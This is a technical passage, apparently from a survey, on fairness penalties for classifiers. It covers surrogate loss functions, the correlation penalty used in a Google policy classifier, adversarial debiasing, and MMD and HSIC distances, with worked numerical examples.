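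The guarantee depends on a theorem that the decision gap changes continuously with λ. If the gap is positive at one λ and negative at another, it must be zero somewhere in between. The proof requires a strongly convex objective, one that curves upwards at least as fast as some fixed parabola. A squared regularisation term ensures this for linear and kernel classifiers. The proof also requires that R be bounded, that almost nobody's score fall exactly on the threshold, and that the data meet some technical conditions. Padh, Antognini and colleagues (2020), in *Addressing Fairness in Classification with a Model-Agnostic Multi-Objective Algorithm*, consider these conditions strong, and neural networks do not generally meet them.

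The theorem is also about the whole population, whereas SearchFair measures the gap on a sample, so Lohaus and colleagues promise fairness only "up to sampling errors". These errors matter more for models that can fit their training data perfectly.

SearchFair had the smallest gaps across the six datasets, matched only by the method of Cotter and colleagues, and it did not need the group attribute to make decisions. But the guarantee does not cover accuracy. On Adult, reaching demographic parity pushed SearchFair and every other fair method close to a constant classifier, which gives everyone the same decision. Lohaus and colleagues prove that a fair and accurate kernel classifier exists if the similarity function separates the classes by a margin and the share of people beyond that margin is about the same in each group.

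Lohaus and colleagues tried two cross-validation rules that select for fairness as well as accuracy, and confirmed that they tend to improve the older methods, such as the linear relaxation. They object, however, that the improvement may then come from the regularisation setting instead of the constraint.

### Steeper substitutes

Padh and colleagues try to bring the substitute closer to the step function by using tanh(c × max(0, s)), which is zero below the threshold and rises towards 1 above it. They prove that it converges to the step function at every fixed score as c grows, but they give no bound on the decision gap for the finite c that training needs. A larger c also makes the gradients less useful. For any c, the function is flat below the threshold, so the people the model rejects contribute no gradient to the penalty.

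*Understanding Fairness Surrogate Functions in Algorithmic Fairness* proposes a sigmoid with an adjustable steepness w. For the eight people, the ordinary sigmoid gives a gap of almost zero. The gap rises to 1.2 points at w = 10, 19.3 at w = 50 and 24.5 at w = 100, close to the true gap of 25. But at w = 100 the curve is almost flat at scores of 0.2 and 0.8, so those two people have almost no influence on the next update. In tests on Adult, COMPAS and Bank, the steeper sigmoid gave smaller and more stable decision gaps than unbounded substitutes.

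Suppose everyone's sigmoid value is within γ of 0 or 1, and the groups' average values differ by at most ε. Each group's average is then within γ of its actual decision rate, so the decision rates differ by at most ε + 2γ. *Fair Supervised Learning Through Constraints on Smooth Nonconvex Unfairness-Measure Surrogates* (Khatti, Robinson and Curtis, 2025) gives the bound as ε + γ, which is too small. If everyone in one group has a value of 0.9 and everyone in the other has 0.1, then γ is 0.1 and ε is 0.8, so ε + γ is 0.9, but the decision rates differ by 1. The correct bound weakens when many people's scores are near the threshold, where the sigmoid is close to 0.5. The linear relaxation has no comparable bound because its scores can be arbitrarily large, while the sigmoid stays between 0 and 1.

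Khatti and colleagues used these substitutes in constraints instead of penalties. They trained a network with two hidden layers on Adult and a linear model on Law School, a dataset of 20,798 law students. The constraint required the lower positive rate to be at least a chosen fraction of the higher one. With an ordinary sigmoid, the models fell far short of the required ratio. A sigmoid 50 times as steep brought the ratio close to the required value, as did a similarly steep ramp with rounded corners. Requiring a ratio of 0.8 on Adult gave an accuracy of 81.4%. These figures come from the training data, but they report similar results on test data.

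Kim, Ohn and colleagues (2022), in *SLIDE*, prove that a model trained with their own substitute asymptotically meets the true fairness constraint as the amount of data grows.

### When the score leads to the optimal decision

With unlimited data and a perfect optimiser, a substitute can lead to the best possible decisions even if it approximates the gap poorly. Song, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Surrogate Losses for Fairness-Aware Classification*, worked out when this happens. For demographic parity, their true objective is half the error rate plus λ times the covariance between the group and the decision. Logistic regression with Zafar and colleagues' term, in penalised form, instead uses the cross-entropy loss and the covariance between the group and the score.

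Take all the people who share the same features. Let r be the probability that their label is positive, q the probability that they belong to group 1, and p the share of group 1 in the population. The optimal decision is positive when S is above 0.5, where:

S = r − λ × (q − p)

With p = 0.5 and λ = 0.5, people with r = 0.6 and q = 0.9 have S = 0.4. The optimal rule gives them a negative decision, although most of them have a positive label, because their features strongly suggest membership of the group that λ holds back. The penalised logistic loss for the same people, at score s, is:

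ln(1 + eˢ) − S × s

The logistic loss has slope sigmoid(s) − S in the score s, so its minimum is where sigmoid(s) = S. That score is above zero exactly when S is above 0.5, so it gives the same decision as the optimal rule.

This works only if S is between 0 and 1 for everyone. People with r = 0.1 and q = 0.9 have S = −0.1 at the same λ, so the loss keeps falling as their score goes to minus infinity. For them, λ must stay below 0.25. The largest permissible λ for a population therefore depends on its most extreme members.

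The general theorem reduces the question to the slopes of the loss functions at a score of zero. For demographic parity, the difference between the slopes for the two labels must equal the difference between the slopes of the fairness term for the two groups. A further condition places the decision boundary correctly. Logistic loss with the linear term meets both conditions. Song and colleagues also bound the error from imperfect training. For example, if the penalised loss is within 0.02 of its minimum, the true objective is within √(0.02/2) = 0.1 of its own minimum.

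This does not contradict Lohaus and colleagues. The optimal classifier for a given λ may still have a decision gap, and the λ that equalises average scores generally does not equalise decisions. The theorem also assumes that the model can represent any function of the features, whereas a linear model with the wrong features may be far from the optimal rule. The theorem therefore supports using the linear term to guide training, but λ still has to be set by counting decisions, as SearchFair does.

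Song and colleagues' experiment shows why that count matters. They predicted serious delinquency for 150,000 borrowers and compared those under 25 with everyone else. For an SVM that weighted missed delinquencies four times as heavily as false alarms, the gap in true positive rates was 12.7 points without a penalty. The gap fell to 0.15 points at λ = 0.9, with almost no change in the weighted error, but rose to 48.9 points at λ = 2. Only about 217 delinquent borrowers were under 25, so the sampling error in their true positive rate alone is about 3 points, and the near-zero gap at λ = 0.9 is partly luck.

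### Building the constraint into the network

*Differentiable Optimization Layers for Guaranteed Fairness in Deep Learning* replaces the penalty with a final layer. The network produces raw scores for a batch of people, and the layer finds the closest set of scores, by squared distance, that satisfies linear constraints such as equal group averages. Training includes this layer, so the earlier layers adapt to the correction.

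The layer's output provably changes smoothly almost everywhere, and the layer provably cannot magnify gradients. The layer also removes any part of the gradient that would push the scores across an active constraint. If every batch meets the limit and has the same mix of groups, the combined data meet it too. For small batches, the method adjusts a multiplier from one batch to the next, and the average gap across batches falls to the limit in the long run.

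With two groups and one active constraint, the closest permitted scores come from adding one constant to every score in group A and another to every score in group B. The layer therefore needs each person's group for every prediction, whereas a model trained with a penalty does not.

In tests on CelebA with five image models, the layer reached 81% to 92% accuracy at detecting smiles, 0.5 to 3 points more than applying the same correction only after training. Penalties strong enough to meet the same limit on average scores reduced accuracy to 50%. That limit was strict for a penalty, at only 0.001 on the raw scores, and a looser one might have allowed a more useful compromise.

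The guarantee covers average scores, which is what a developer wants when the score is itself the outcome, such as a predicted wage. Yes-or-no decisions can still be unequal. The layer would return the eight people's scores unchanged, leaving the 25-point gap in place.

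## The correlation penalty and its use in a production classifier

A layer that corrects scores at prediction time needs every person's group, and Google knew the group of only a few users of its policy classifier. Beutel and colleagues therefore put the correction in the training loss, where a small sample with known groups can supply it. Their method, absolute correlation regularisation, penalises the correlation r between the group attribute and the score:

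total loss = main loss + λ × |r|

r = [ (1/N) × Σ (Gᵢ − Ḡ) × (sᵢ − s̄) ] / (σ_G × σ_s)

The numerator is the covariance. The denominator is the product of the standard deviations σ_G and σ_s, which measure how widely the group attribute and the scores spread around their averages, Ḡ and s̄. Each training update uses a small batch of examples, and the sum covers only the true negatives in that batch. Without the absolute value, the model could keep lowering its loss by pushing r below zero, which would reverse the gap instead of closing it.

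The formula printed in the paper is wrong. It multiplies the sum of the scores' deviations from their average by the sum of the group attribute's deviations from its average. Deviations from an average always add up to zero, so the penalty would be zero for every model.

### What dividing by the spread changes

For two groups coded 0 and 1, the covariance is p(1 − p) × (m₁ − m₀), where p is now group 1's share of the true negatives and m₁ and m₀ are the groups' average scores. The standard deviation of G is √(p(1 − p)). Dividing the covariance by both standard deviations gives:

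r = √(p(1 − p)) × (m₁ − m₀) / σ_s

Statisticians call this the point-biserial correlation. The *pointbiserialr* function in SciPy, a Python library for scientific computing, uses an equivalent formula. According to its documentation, testing whether r differs from zero is the same as testing whether the two averages differ.

The correlation is less sensitive to group size than the covariance is. Its factor √(p(1 − p)) falls from 0.5 for equal groups to 0.22 when one group makes up 5% of the data, while the covariance's factor p(1 − p) falls from 0.25 to 0.05.

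The correlation also does not depend on the scale of the scores. If a model halves all its scores, the mean score gap and the covariance both halve, so a covariance penalty falls even though no decision changes at a threshold of zero. The correlation stays the same because σ_s halves too. Its absolute value never exceeds 1, so the correlation penalty can add at most λ to the loss, whatever units the scores are in.

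Dividing by σ_s has drawbacks, however. The penalty is no longer convex, even for a linear model, so developers lose the guarantee that Zafar and colleagues had. (A limit of exactly zero still permits the same models under either measure, provided the scores vary.) And a model can now lower the penalty without narrowing the gap between the groups' averages, because σ_s includes the spread within each group:

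σ_s² = average variance within the groups + p(1 − p) × (m₁ − m₀)²

Suppose a batch contains two true negatives from each group, and the decision threshold is 0.7.

| | Group A scores | Group B scores | Mean score gap | Correlation | False positive rates (A, B) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 0.2, 0.4 | 0.4, 0.6 | 0.2 | 0.71 | 0%, 0% |
| After | 0.0, 0.6 | 0.2, 0.8 | 0.2 | 0.32 | 0%, 50% |

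Spreading the scores out cuts the correlation by more than half and leaves the mean score gap unchanged, but it creates a false positive in group B. The main loss normally discourages such spreading because it increases when scores move away from their labels. How well it does so depends on λ and on how freely the model can move individual scores.

A correlation of zero means only that the groups' average scores are equal, so it does not rule out the unequal decisions in the earlier example of eight people. The documentation of TensorFlow, Google's machine-learning library, incorrectly describes this penalty as zero "if and only if the two distributions it is comparing are indistinguishable", since many distributions that differ also give zero. Maximum mean discrepancy, which Google researchers later tested against the correlation penalty, compares the whole distributions.

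The penalty is also used outside Google. *Fairness Constraints in High-Dimensional Generalized Linear Models* (2026) adds a correlation-based penalty to logistic regression with many features, where the group attribute is only an estimate.

### The policy classifier

The classifier scored items belonging to users of a product that Beutel and colleagues do not name. Several human raters scored each item in a sample between 0 and 1, and the team treated the average rating, y, as the truth. Ratings were expensive, and few items broke the policy, so a random sample contained few high ratings. The model learned to predict y by minimising squared error. An item with y below the decision threshold, τ, is a true negative.

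The team compared each of two groups, called Group 1 and Group 2, with users outside it. They published ratios of false positive rates but withheld the rates as too sensitive. The original linear model wrongly acted against items from Group 1 at 5.3 times the rate for other users' items. For Group 2 the ratio was 2.18. False negative rates were generally lower for these groups, as far as the team could tell from limited data, so the model was erring towards action against them. The team had too few users with known demographics to study combinations of groups.

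### Conditional equality

These ratios depend on which items the evaluation includes. The team had sampled items in proportion to their usage, and the two groups in each comparison differed in more than demographics. For one demographic attribute, the groups used the product for different purposes and addressed different audiences. Even among true negatives, the disadvantaged group had a larger share of items with ratings close to the threshold, where raters were unsure.

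Differences of this kind can produce a large ratio even if the model treats equally difficult items alike. Suppose the model wrongly acts against 1% of clearly acceptable items and 21% of borderline ones, regardless of who posted them. If half of one group's acceptable items are borderline, its false positive rate is 11%. If a tenth of everyone else's acceptable items are borderline, their false positive rate is 3%. The ratio is about 3.7, although the two groups have identical rates within each category.

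To separate the two effects, Beutel and colleagues defined conditional equality of opportunity. It requires equal false positive rates among items that share the same value a of some further feature A:

P(D = 1 | G = 1, y < τ, A = a) = P(D = 1 | G = 0, y < τ, A = a), for every value a

They combine the gaps at each value of A into a single weighted average. By default every value has the same weight, but a developer can instead weight the values by the disadvantaged group's own mix of items. For example, if the gap is 1 point on clear items and 10 points on borderline ones, and 90% of the group's items are clear, equal weights give 5.5 points and the group's own mix gives 1.9.

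Conditional parity comes from *On conditional parity as a notion of non-discrimination in machine learning* (Ritov, Sun and Zhao, 2017), which shows that demographic parity and equalized odds are special cases of it. One of the paper's examples is graduate admission at the University of California, Berkeley, in 1973. The university admitted 44% of male applicants and 35% of female applicants, but a comparison within departments found a small bias in favour of women, who had tended to apply to departments with lower admission rates.

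The test then depends on the choice of A. Ritov and colleagues warn that conditioning on a stand-in for the group attribute makes the test meaningless. If an insurer compares drivers only within the same postcode, and postcodes closely correlate with race, it will find no difference however much more it charges minority neighbourhoods. *Machine learning fairness notions* (2020) notes that a decision maker could also pick the conditioning features to game the test, and recommends that domain experts or legal officials choose them.

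Beutel and colleagues conditioned on the average rating. They decided against conditioning on the item's use case because the metric would then allow the model to make more errors on some uses than on others, and a group that preferred the error-prone uses would face more errors. They treat the rating as a measure of how difficult an item is to judge, and argue that a mistake by the model is understandable if people cannot agree on whether the item breaks the policy.

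Conditioning gives a fairer comparison only when the raters are unbiased. If they judge acceptable items from Group 1 too harshly, those items move closer to the threshold, and the metric counts the model's extra errors on them as errors on difficult items, which hides part of the problem. Beutel and colleagues assume that the ratings are unbiased and acknowledge that this is hard to check.

Developers may also have to estimate the conditioning feature, because few datasets record it together with the group. In a later theoretical study, *Measuring Model Fairness under Noisy Covariates*, Prost, Awasthi and colleagues (2021) analyze how far such estimates distort the measured gap. They consider a classifier that predicts the feature, such as the topic of a comment. If its precision (the share of its positive predictions that are right) and recall (the share of true cases it finds) are at least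 90% in both groups, the measured gap can still be wrong by up to 20 percentage points, which is larger than many gaps a developer would want to detect. They derive tighter bounds for cases where the classifier's errors partly cancel out, and also analyze errors in the true labels.

### Results for the two groups

Conditioning on the rating evidently cut the linear model's ratio for Group 1 from 5.3 to 2.62. Beutel and colleagues do not label the later ratios as conditioned, but their charts plot false positive rates by average rating, and conditioning would explain why the same model has two ratios. They then changed the model step by step.

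| Model | Group 1 ratio | Group 2 ratio |
|---|---|---|
| Linear, unconditioned | 5.3 | 2.18 |
| Linear, conditioned on rating | 2.62 | 1.76 |
| Neural network | 1.44 | 1.25 or 1.37 |
| Neural network with adversarial training for Group 1 | 1.04 | not reported |
| Neural network with correlation penalty for Group 1 | 1.05 | 1.31 |
| Neural network with correlation penalties for both groups | not reported | 1.11 |

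Three quarters of Group 1's drop from 2.62 to 1.05 came from replacing the linear model with a neural network with one hidden layer, before the team added any fairness term. The network also lowered the group's false positive rate itself. The correlation penalty then removed most of the remaining difference.

Group 2 did less well. The neural network reduced Group 2's ratio from 1.76 to 1.25, but false positive rates rose for both Group 2 and everyone else. The team also tested whether a penalty for one group would help another by applying it to Group 1 alone and measuring Group 2's ratio. They report that the ratio fell from 1.37 to 1.31, but the network without a penalty had a ratio of 1.25 in the earlier comparison, and they do not explain the difference. Because the two starting values differ by 0.12, an improvement of 0.06 is weak evidence that fairness carries over between groups.

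With separate penalties for both groups, the ratio of Group 2's false positive rate to everyone else's fell to 1.11, but Group 2's own rate did not fall. The rate for everyone else must therefore have risen, by at least 13% if the starting ratio was 1.25 and at least 23% if it was 1.37. The penalty, like the covariance constraint, does not distinguish this from an improvement for Group 2. Beutel and colleagues call for work on making the model more accurate for such groups, not only narrowing the gap.

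The penalty also doesn't match the metric. In the paper's formula, the penalty compares the average scores of all true negatives, whatever their ratings. In the example with clear and borderline items, the group with more borderline items would have a higher average score even under a model that satisfied conditional equality. A strong penalty would therefore push the model to score that group's items lower than equally borderline items from other users. The team notes that developers can adapt the penalty to other criteria by reweighting or resampling the examples.

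The study gives no figures for overall accuracy, so it is unclear how much the penalty reduces it. Beutel and colleagues evaluated the classifier on items already in the service, so uses that the old system handled badly may be missing from the data. Their findings apply to a single decision at a known threshold. For systems that rank items instead, Google researchers adapted the correlation penalty to pairs of items.

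### Why the team replaced adversarial training

Adversarial training had achieved a ratio of 1.04 for Group 1, practically the same as the correlation penalty's 1.05. It adds a second model, the adversary, which learns to predict a person's group from what the main model has learned. The main model is trained to make good predictions while making the adversary fail.

Several members of the team had worked on the method before. In *Data Decisions and Theoretical Implications when Adversarially Learning Fair Representations*, Beutel, Chen and colleagues (2017) attached the adversary to a neural network's hidden layer. Training updates the adversary's parameters to improve its guesses. The method reverses the sign of the gradient that reaches the shared layers and multiplies it by λ, so those layers change in a way that makes the guesses worse. As with a penalty on the mean score gap, the choice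 of examples for the adversary determines which fairness criterion the method encourages. In their tests on Adult, 500 examples with a known group were enough to have a clear effect in most cases. A sample with equal numbers of men and women reduced the gaps much more than an unbalanced one and made the results more consistent between runs, but it also reduced accuracy more.

Zhang, Lemoine and Mitchell (2018), in *Mitigating Unwanted Biases with Adversarial Learning*, gave the adversary the model's output instead of a hidden layer. They proved that if even the best possible adversary does no better with the output than without it, the output is independent of the group. Independence is a much stronger condition than zero correlation. In the example of eight people, the correlation is zero, but no score occurs in both groups, so an ideal adversary could identify everyone's group from the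 score.

The two methods coincide when the adversary is weak. Suppose that it can only fit a straight line to predict G from the score, and that its loss is the average squared error. The smallest error it can reach is:

p(1 − p) × (1 − r²)

This straight-line adversary performs worst when r is zero, so training against it has the same target as the correlation penalty. But a developer can calculate the penalty directly from each batch, without training a second model. Zhang and colleagues similarly observe that an adversary restricted to linear functions removes only linear relationships.

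The stronger guarantee holds only if training converges, meaning that both models settle. The main model and the adversary have opposing goals, so improving one changes the problem the other is solving. Zhang and colleagues concede that convergence is hard to guarantee in theory and in practice, and that neural networks mostly do not meet the assumptions of their convergence proof. Beutel and colleagues found adversarial training sometimes unstable and hard to do reliably. They needed a system that engineers could maintain, so they chose a penalty that made training steadier, even though there is no proof that it leads to equal false positive rates.

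Beutel and colleagues did not publish a measurement of the instability, and the nearly identical ratios are no evidence that the penalty produces fairer models. In a preprint, they described the penalty as improving fairness "more effectively than previous approaches", but they dropped that phrase from the conference version.

Later evidence mostly supports their experience. *FFB* (Han, Chi and colleagues, 2023) compared methods that act during training in 45,079 experiments on 14 datasets. With most methods, a larger penalty weight gave smaller gaps between groups. Adversarial debiasing gave scattered results with no consistent trade-off between accuracy and fairness, even though Han and colleagues used the reversed gradient to steady it. They did not test the correlation penalty, but a closely related penalty on the mean score gap responded to its weight as intended. Not all adversarial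 methods were unstable, however. LAFTR, which trains its adversary on a learned representation of each person, had the steadiest fairness measures during training of any method in the experiments.

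## Maximum mean discrepancy

Adversarial training is meant to produce scores that contain no information about the group, but it requires a second, competing model. Maximum mean discrepancy (MMD) has the same purpose and requires only a formula. It is a distance between two distributions that a developer can calculate from two lists of scores. With a suitable measure of similarity between scores, it is zero only if the distributions are identical. In *A Kernel Two-Sample Test* (2012), Gretton, Borgwardt and colleagues used it to test whether two samples come from the same distribution, for example whether tissue measurements from two laboratories are alike enough to analyse together. Prost and colleagues put it into the training loss in place of the correlation penalty.

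### Average similarity within and between groups

A kernel is a function that takes two scores, x and y, and returns their similarity. The Gaussian kernel is:

k(x, y) = exp(−(x − y)² / l²)

The Gaussian kernel, exp(−(x − y)² / l²), equals 1 for identical scores and falls towards 0 as they move apart. The kernel length l sets how quickly it falls. With l = 0.2, the similarity is 0.94 for scores that differ by 0.05, 0.37 for a difference of 0.2 and 0.02 for a difference of 0.4. The Laplace kernel, exp(−|x − y| / l), drops faster at first and has a longer tail.

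MMD combines three average similarities:

squared MMD = (two people from A) + (two people from B) − 2 × (one person from each)

If the groups have the same distribution of scores, drawing one person from each is no different from drawing two people from A or two from B, so the three averages are equal and cancel out.

In the example of eight people, group A scores 0.2, 0.4, 0.6 and 0.8, and group B scores 0.45 three times and 0.65 once. Suppose first that these are the whole populations, so two random draws from a group can pick the same person. With l = 0.2, the average similarity is 0.393 within group A, 0.763 within group B, where three people share a score, and 0.439 between the groups. The squared MMD is 0.393 + 0.763 − 2 × 0.439 = 0.278, although the covariance is zero.

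The word "maximum" comes from another definition of the same quantity. The mean score gap compares the groups' averages of s, but a developer could also compare their averages of another function f(s). MMD is the largest difference in averages that any function in a chosen class can produce. Gretton and colleagues prove that for the class of smooth functions belonging to a kernel, the square of this difference is the formula above. The function that produces it, which they call the witness function, is proportional to a score's average similarity to group A minus its average similarity to group B. For the eight people, this difference in similarity is 0.19 at a score of 0.2, −0.40 at 0.45 and 0.17 at 0.8. It is positive at both ends, where only group A has members, and negative in the middle, where group B is concentrated.

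An MMD penalty pushes group A's members towards scores where the witness function is lower, so the person at 0.2 moves up and the person at 0.8 moves down. A covariance penalty pushes every member of a group in the same direction by the same amount, so it cannot narrow group A's spread this way.

Other classes of functions give other distances. If f can be any step function that jumps from 0 to 1, the largest difference in averages is the Kolmogorov–Smirnov distance, which is the widest decision gap at any threshold. For the eight people, it is 50 points, at thresholds such as 0.42. This distance is closer to what a developer wants to control, but unlike MMD's smooth functions, step functions have no useful gradient.

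### Why zero means identical distributions

Gretton and colleagues' proof for kernels such as the Gaussian and the Laplace has three steps:

1. Two distributions are identical if every bounded continuous function has the same average under both.
2. On a bounded range, such as scores from 0 to 1, the functions belonging to these kernels can approximate any continuous function to within any error ε.
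3. If MMD is zero, all the kernel's functions have equal averages under the two distributions. The averages of any continuous function can then differ by at most 2ε. Since ε can be as small as one likes, they do not differ at all.

Some kernels lack this property. A polynomial kernel of degree two yields only quadratic functions, so the maximum mean discrepancy is zero for any two distributions with the same mean and variance, even if one has much heavier tails. Gretton and colleagues illustrate the Gaussian kernel's advantage with a normal and a Laplace distribution, both with mean 0 and variance 1. The Laplace distribution has more mass at the centre and in the tails, and the witness function is negative there.

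If two groups have identical score distributions, they have equal positive decision rates at every threshold. Prost and colleagues compute MMD only over examples whose true label is negative, in which case identical distributions give equal false positive rates at every threshold. Equality at every threshold matters when the threshold may change after training.

Training rarely reduces the MMD to exactly zero, and a small MMD does not guarantee a small decision gap. Suppose everyone in group A scores 0.49 and everyone in group B scores 0.51. With l = 0.2, the squared MMD is 0.020, about a fourteenth of its value for the eight people. Yet at a threshold of 0.5, the decision gap is 100 percentage points. The MMD is small because it compares the groups using smooth functions, which change little between 0.49 and 0.51, while the threshold falls between the two scores and gives the groups opposite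 decisions.

### Whole populations and samples

Now suppose that the eight people are two samples of four, drawn from much larger groups. The usual estimate of the squared MMD then leaves out the pairs in which a person meets themselves:

average over pairs of different people in A + the same for B − 2 × average over all pairs between A and B

The average similarity falls from 0.393 to 0.190 in group A and from 0.763 to 0.684 in group B, while the average between the groups stays at 0.439. The estimate is 0.190 + 0.684 − 2 × 0.439 = −0.004.

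The two answers differ because a person's similarity to themselves is always 1. In a population of four, a quarter of random pairs really do consist of the same person twice. In a large population almost none do, so counting them in a sample of four inflates the similarity within each group. If both samples came from one distribution, where two random people have an average similarity of μ, the version that keeps the self-pairs would on average equal:

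(1/m + 1/n) × (1 − μ)

Here m and n are the sample sizes. With m = n = 4 and μ = 0.44, the expression equals 0.28. The value of 0.278 is about what we would expect from two samples of four drawn from the same distribution, so the data give no evidence that the larger groups differ.

The estimate of squared MMD without self-pairs can be negative, even though a squared distance cannot. Gretton and colleagues call this estimate unbiased because its errors average out to zero, so it can fall below the true value as well as above it. *Regularized $f$-Divergence Kernel Tests* (2026) gives it as the unbiased estimate with the smallest variance. Prost and colleagues' formula for "MMD" is the squared version with self-pairs. With 100 people in each sample and the same μ, the self-pairs add only about 0.011, but they can add more in training, where batches often contain far fewer people from the smaller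 group.

### The kernel length

The kernel length determines which differences between the groups count. If l is much larger than the spread of the scores, the Gaussian kernel is nearly 1 − (x − y)²/l², and the squared MMD is close to:

2 × (mean score gap)² / l²

The penalty then measures little more than the difference in averages. If the eight people are treated as whole populations, the squared MMD drops from 0.278 at l = 0.2 to 0.005 at l = 1.

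A very short kernel length fails in the opposite way. At l = 0.02 the squared MMD is 0.874, because even scores of 0.40 and 0.45 count as almost entirely different. But the person at 0.2 has no neighbours within the kernel's range, so a small change in their score doesn't change this large penalty, and training has no direction in which to move the score.

Prost and colleagues tested different kernel lengths l on Adult with penalty weights of 0.1, 1 and 5. Accuracy fell slightly as l decreased from 10 to 0.1 and sharply below 0.1, while the false positive rate gap was smallest at intermediate lengths. The best compromise was between 0.1 and 0.5, close to the standard deviation of the model's predicted probabilities. They propose setting l near that standard deviation and expect the rule to work for other distributions, though this test used only one dataset. The eight scores have a standard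 deviation of 0.17, so 0.2 is a reasonable length for them.

Other researchers write the Gaussian kernel as exp(−(x − y)² / 2σ²), so l² = 2σ², and the same bandwidth value gives a different kernel in each notation. In *Fair Feature Distillation for Visual Recognition*, Jung, Lee and colleagues (2021) set σ² to the average squared distance between data points. For a single score, that makes l about twice the score's standard deviation.

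Unlike the correlation penalty, the MMD penalty depends on the scale of the scores when the kernel length l is fixed. Halving all eight scores cuts the squared MMD from 0.278 to 0.090. Recomputing l from the current scores would prevent this.

### From covariance to HSIC

The simplest kernel multiplies the two scores, so that k(x, y) = xy. The average similarity between groups is then the product of their average scores, and the formula becomes:

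squared MMD = m_A² + m_B² − 2 × m_A × m_B = (m_A − m_B)²

With this linear kernel, MMD is the mean score gap, and the covariance and correlation penalties are rescaled versions of that gap. Prost and colleagues suggest that the correlation penalty leaves some bias because it matches only the mean and variance of the two samples. But zero correlation requires only equal means, and the two groups in the eight-person example have very different variances.

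Equal means are enough if the system makes each decision at random, with the score as the probability of a positive decision. Buyl and De Bie (2022) point out in *Optimal Transport of Classifiers to Fairness* that zero covariance with each group is then equivalent to demographic parity. Both groups in the example would have a positive rate of 50% under this rule. The 25-point gap appears only because the system applies a threshold to the scores instead.

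The Hilbert–Schmidt independence criterion (HSIC) extends covariance to kernels. It measures the dependence between two variables instead of the distance between two groups. For a group attribute G of 0 or 1, with a share p of people in group 1, one version is:

HSIC = average over all pairs (i, j) of k(sᵢ, sⱼ) × (Gᵢ − p) × (Gⱼ − p)

Pairs within group 1 make up p² of all pairs, and each has a weight of (1 − p)². Pairs within group 0 make up (1 − p)² and have a weight of p². Mixed pairs make up 2p(1 − p) and have a weight of −p(1 − p). Adding the three contributions gives:

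HSIC = p²(1 − p)² × squared MMD

For the eight people, HSIC is 0.0625 × 0.278 = 0.017. With a linear kernel, HSIC is the squared covariance, and it has the same weakness as covariance with small groups. When one group makes up 5% of the data, the first factor is about 28 times smaller than for equal groups, and so is the HSIC penalty for the same difference in scores. By contrast, MMD doesn't depend on group sizes.

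### Continuous attributes

MMD needs separate groups, but HSIC also works for continuous attributes such as age. For age, the developer replaces (Gᵢ − p) × (Gⱼ − p) with a centered kernel that compares two people's ages. To center the kernel matrix, the developer subtracts the row and column averages from each entry and adds back the overall average.

Suppose a third of people are 20 years old, a third are 40 and a third are 60, with scores of 0.8, 0.2 and 0.8. The covariance between age and score is zero, because the youngest group's negative contribution cancels the oldest group's positive one. HSIC, with Gaussian kernels of length 0.2 for scores and 20 years for ages, is 0.076. Buyl and De Bie warn that linear constraints can miss this kind of dependence. A similar pattern occurred in the Bank dataset, where the unconstrained classifier favoured clients under 25 or over 60. The covariance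 constraint could detect the difference because Zafar and colleagues had split age into two groups, 25 to 60 and everyone else. It might have missed the difference if they had used age in years.

Maximal correlation, also called the Hirschfeld–Gebelein–Rényi coefficient, is the highest correlation that any function of the score can have with any function of the attribute. It runs from 0 to 1 and is zero only if the score and the attribute are independent. In the age example it is 1, because the score is perfectly correlated with the distance from age 40. It is also 1 for the eight people, since no score occurs in both groups. With two groups, the smallest error of a straight-line adversary is p(1 − p)(1 − r²), and replacing r with the maximal correlation gives the smallest error of an unrestricted adversary.

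Maximal correlation is hard to estimate because it is so general. If scores are continuous, no two people in a sample have exactly the same one, so some function maps every score to that person's group, and the sample value is 1 even for a perfectly fair model. Any practical estimate has to restrict the functions. Gretton and colleagues describe the same trade-off for MMD, whose function class must be rich enough to separate different distributions but restricted enough to estimate from a sample. HSIC allows only the smooth functions defined by its kernels.

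### More than two groups

The direct extension of MMD to more than two groups adds up the distances between all pairs of groups. Chevalley, Bunne and colleagues (2022), in *Invariant Causal Mechanisms through Distribution Matching*, object that the number of pairs grows quadratically with the number of groups. Five groups have 10 pairs, and 60 groups have 1,770.

Jung and colleagues compare each group with one common target instead, which needs only one distance per group. They prove that for K groups:

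sum of squared distances to the target ≥ (1/2K) × sum of squared distances between groups

The right-hand side counts each pair in both orders. The two sides are equal when the target is the average of the groups, just as the total squared distance of points from their mean determines the total squared distance between them. Reducing the left side to zero therefore makes all the groups identical.

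Chevalley and colleagues compute only one distance per training step. They draw a batch from each group, cut each batch at a random point, pool the first parts into one mixture and the remaining parts into another, and penalise the distance between the mixtures. If the groups differ, mixtures that contain them in different proportions will usually differ too. With two groups, if group 1 makes up a share w of one mixture and v of the other, the squared MMD between the mixtures is (w − v)² times that between the groups. The penalty is therefore weaker than one that compares the groups directly, and they argue that this may give a better balance between invariance and accuracy. *$k$-Sample problem based on generalized maximum mean discrepancy* (2018) extends MMD to compare any number of distributions at once.

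All these methods treat differences between groups as symmetrical, but a developer may care more about some groups than others. Nakamoto, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Penalized Fair Regression for Multiple Groups in Chronic Kidney Disease*, give each group its own penalty weight. Their classifier predicts which patients' kidney disease will progress to kidney failure. Training penalises the amount by which the average predicted probability among Black, Hispanic and Asian patients who did progress falls below that of a reference group. They report substantially smaller gaps for several groups without an appreciable loss of overall fit. The penalty does not take the absolute value of the gap, so very large weights would push every prediction towards 1 in the penalised groups and towards 0 in the reference group. They chose the weights by random search, using a measure that combines accuracy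 with actual gaps in decisions.

That search needs a single number to summarise several gaps, and they tested three: an average weighted by group size, an average with equal weights, and the largest gap. The choice can matter a great deal, because weighting by size can almost hide a large gap in a small group. If groups of 9,000, 900 and 100 people have gaps of 1, 2 and 20 percentage points, the three summaries are 1.3, 7.7 and 20 points.

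### Matching internal representations

The penalty can also compare a network's internal representations, the lists of numbers that its hidden layers compute for each person, instead of its scores. This is a stronger requirement, because if the representations have the same distribution in every group, so does any score calculated from them. Score distributions can match across groups even when the representations are very different.

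The variational fair autoencoder, by Louizos and colleagues, compresses each input into a short code and uses a fast approximation of MMD to make the codes similar across groups. This is useful when the data's owner doesn't know how others will use the data. Shen, Wong and Kankanhalli (2021), in *Fair Representation*, consider an owner who sells such codes instead of the original records. If the codes are independent of the group, any prediction the buyer makes from them satisfies demographic parity.

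The guarantee doesn't extend to equality of opportunity. Suppose the code is 0 or 1 with equal probability in both groups, and the true label equals the code in group A and is the opposite in group B. A buyer who predicts that the label equals the code gives both groups the same rate of positive predictions. But everyone in group A with a positive label receives a positive prediction, and nobody in group B with a positive label does. Shen and colleagues show that even a perfectly fair representation can produce the largest possible gap in true positive rates.

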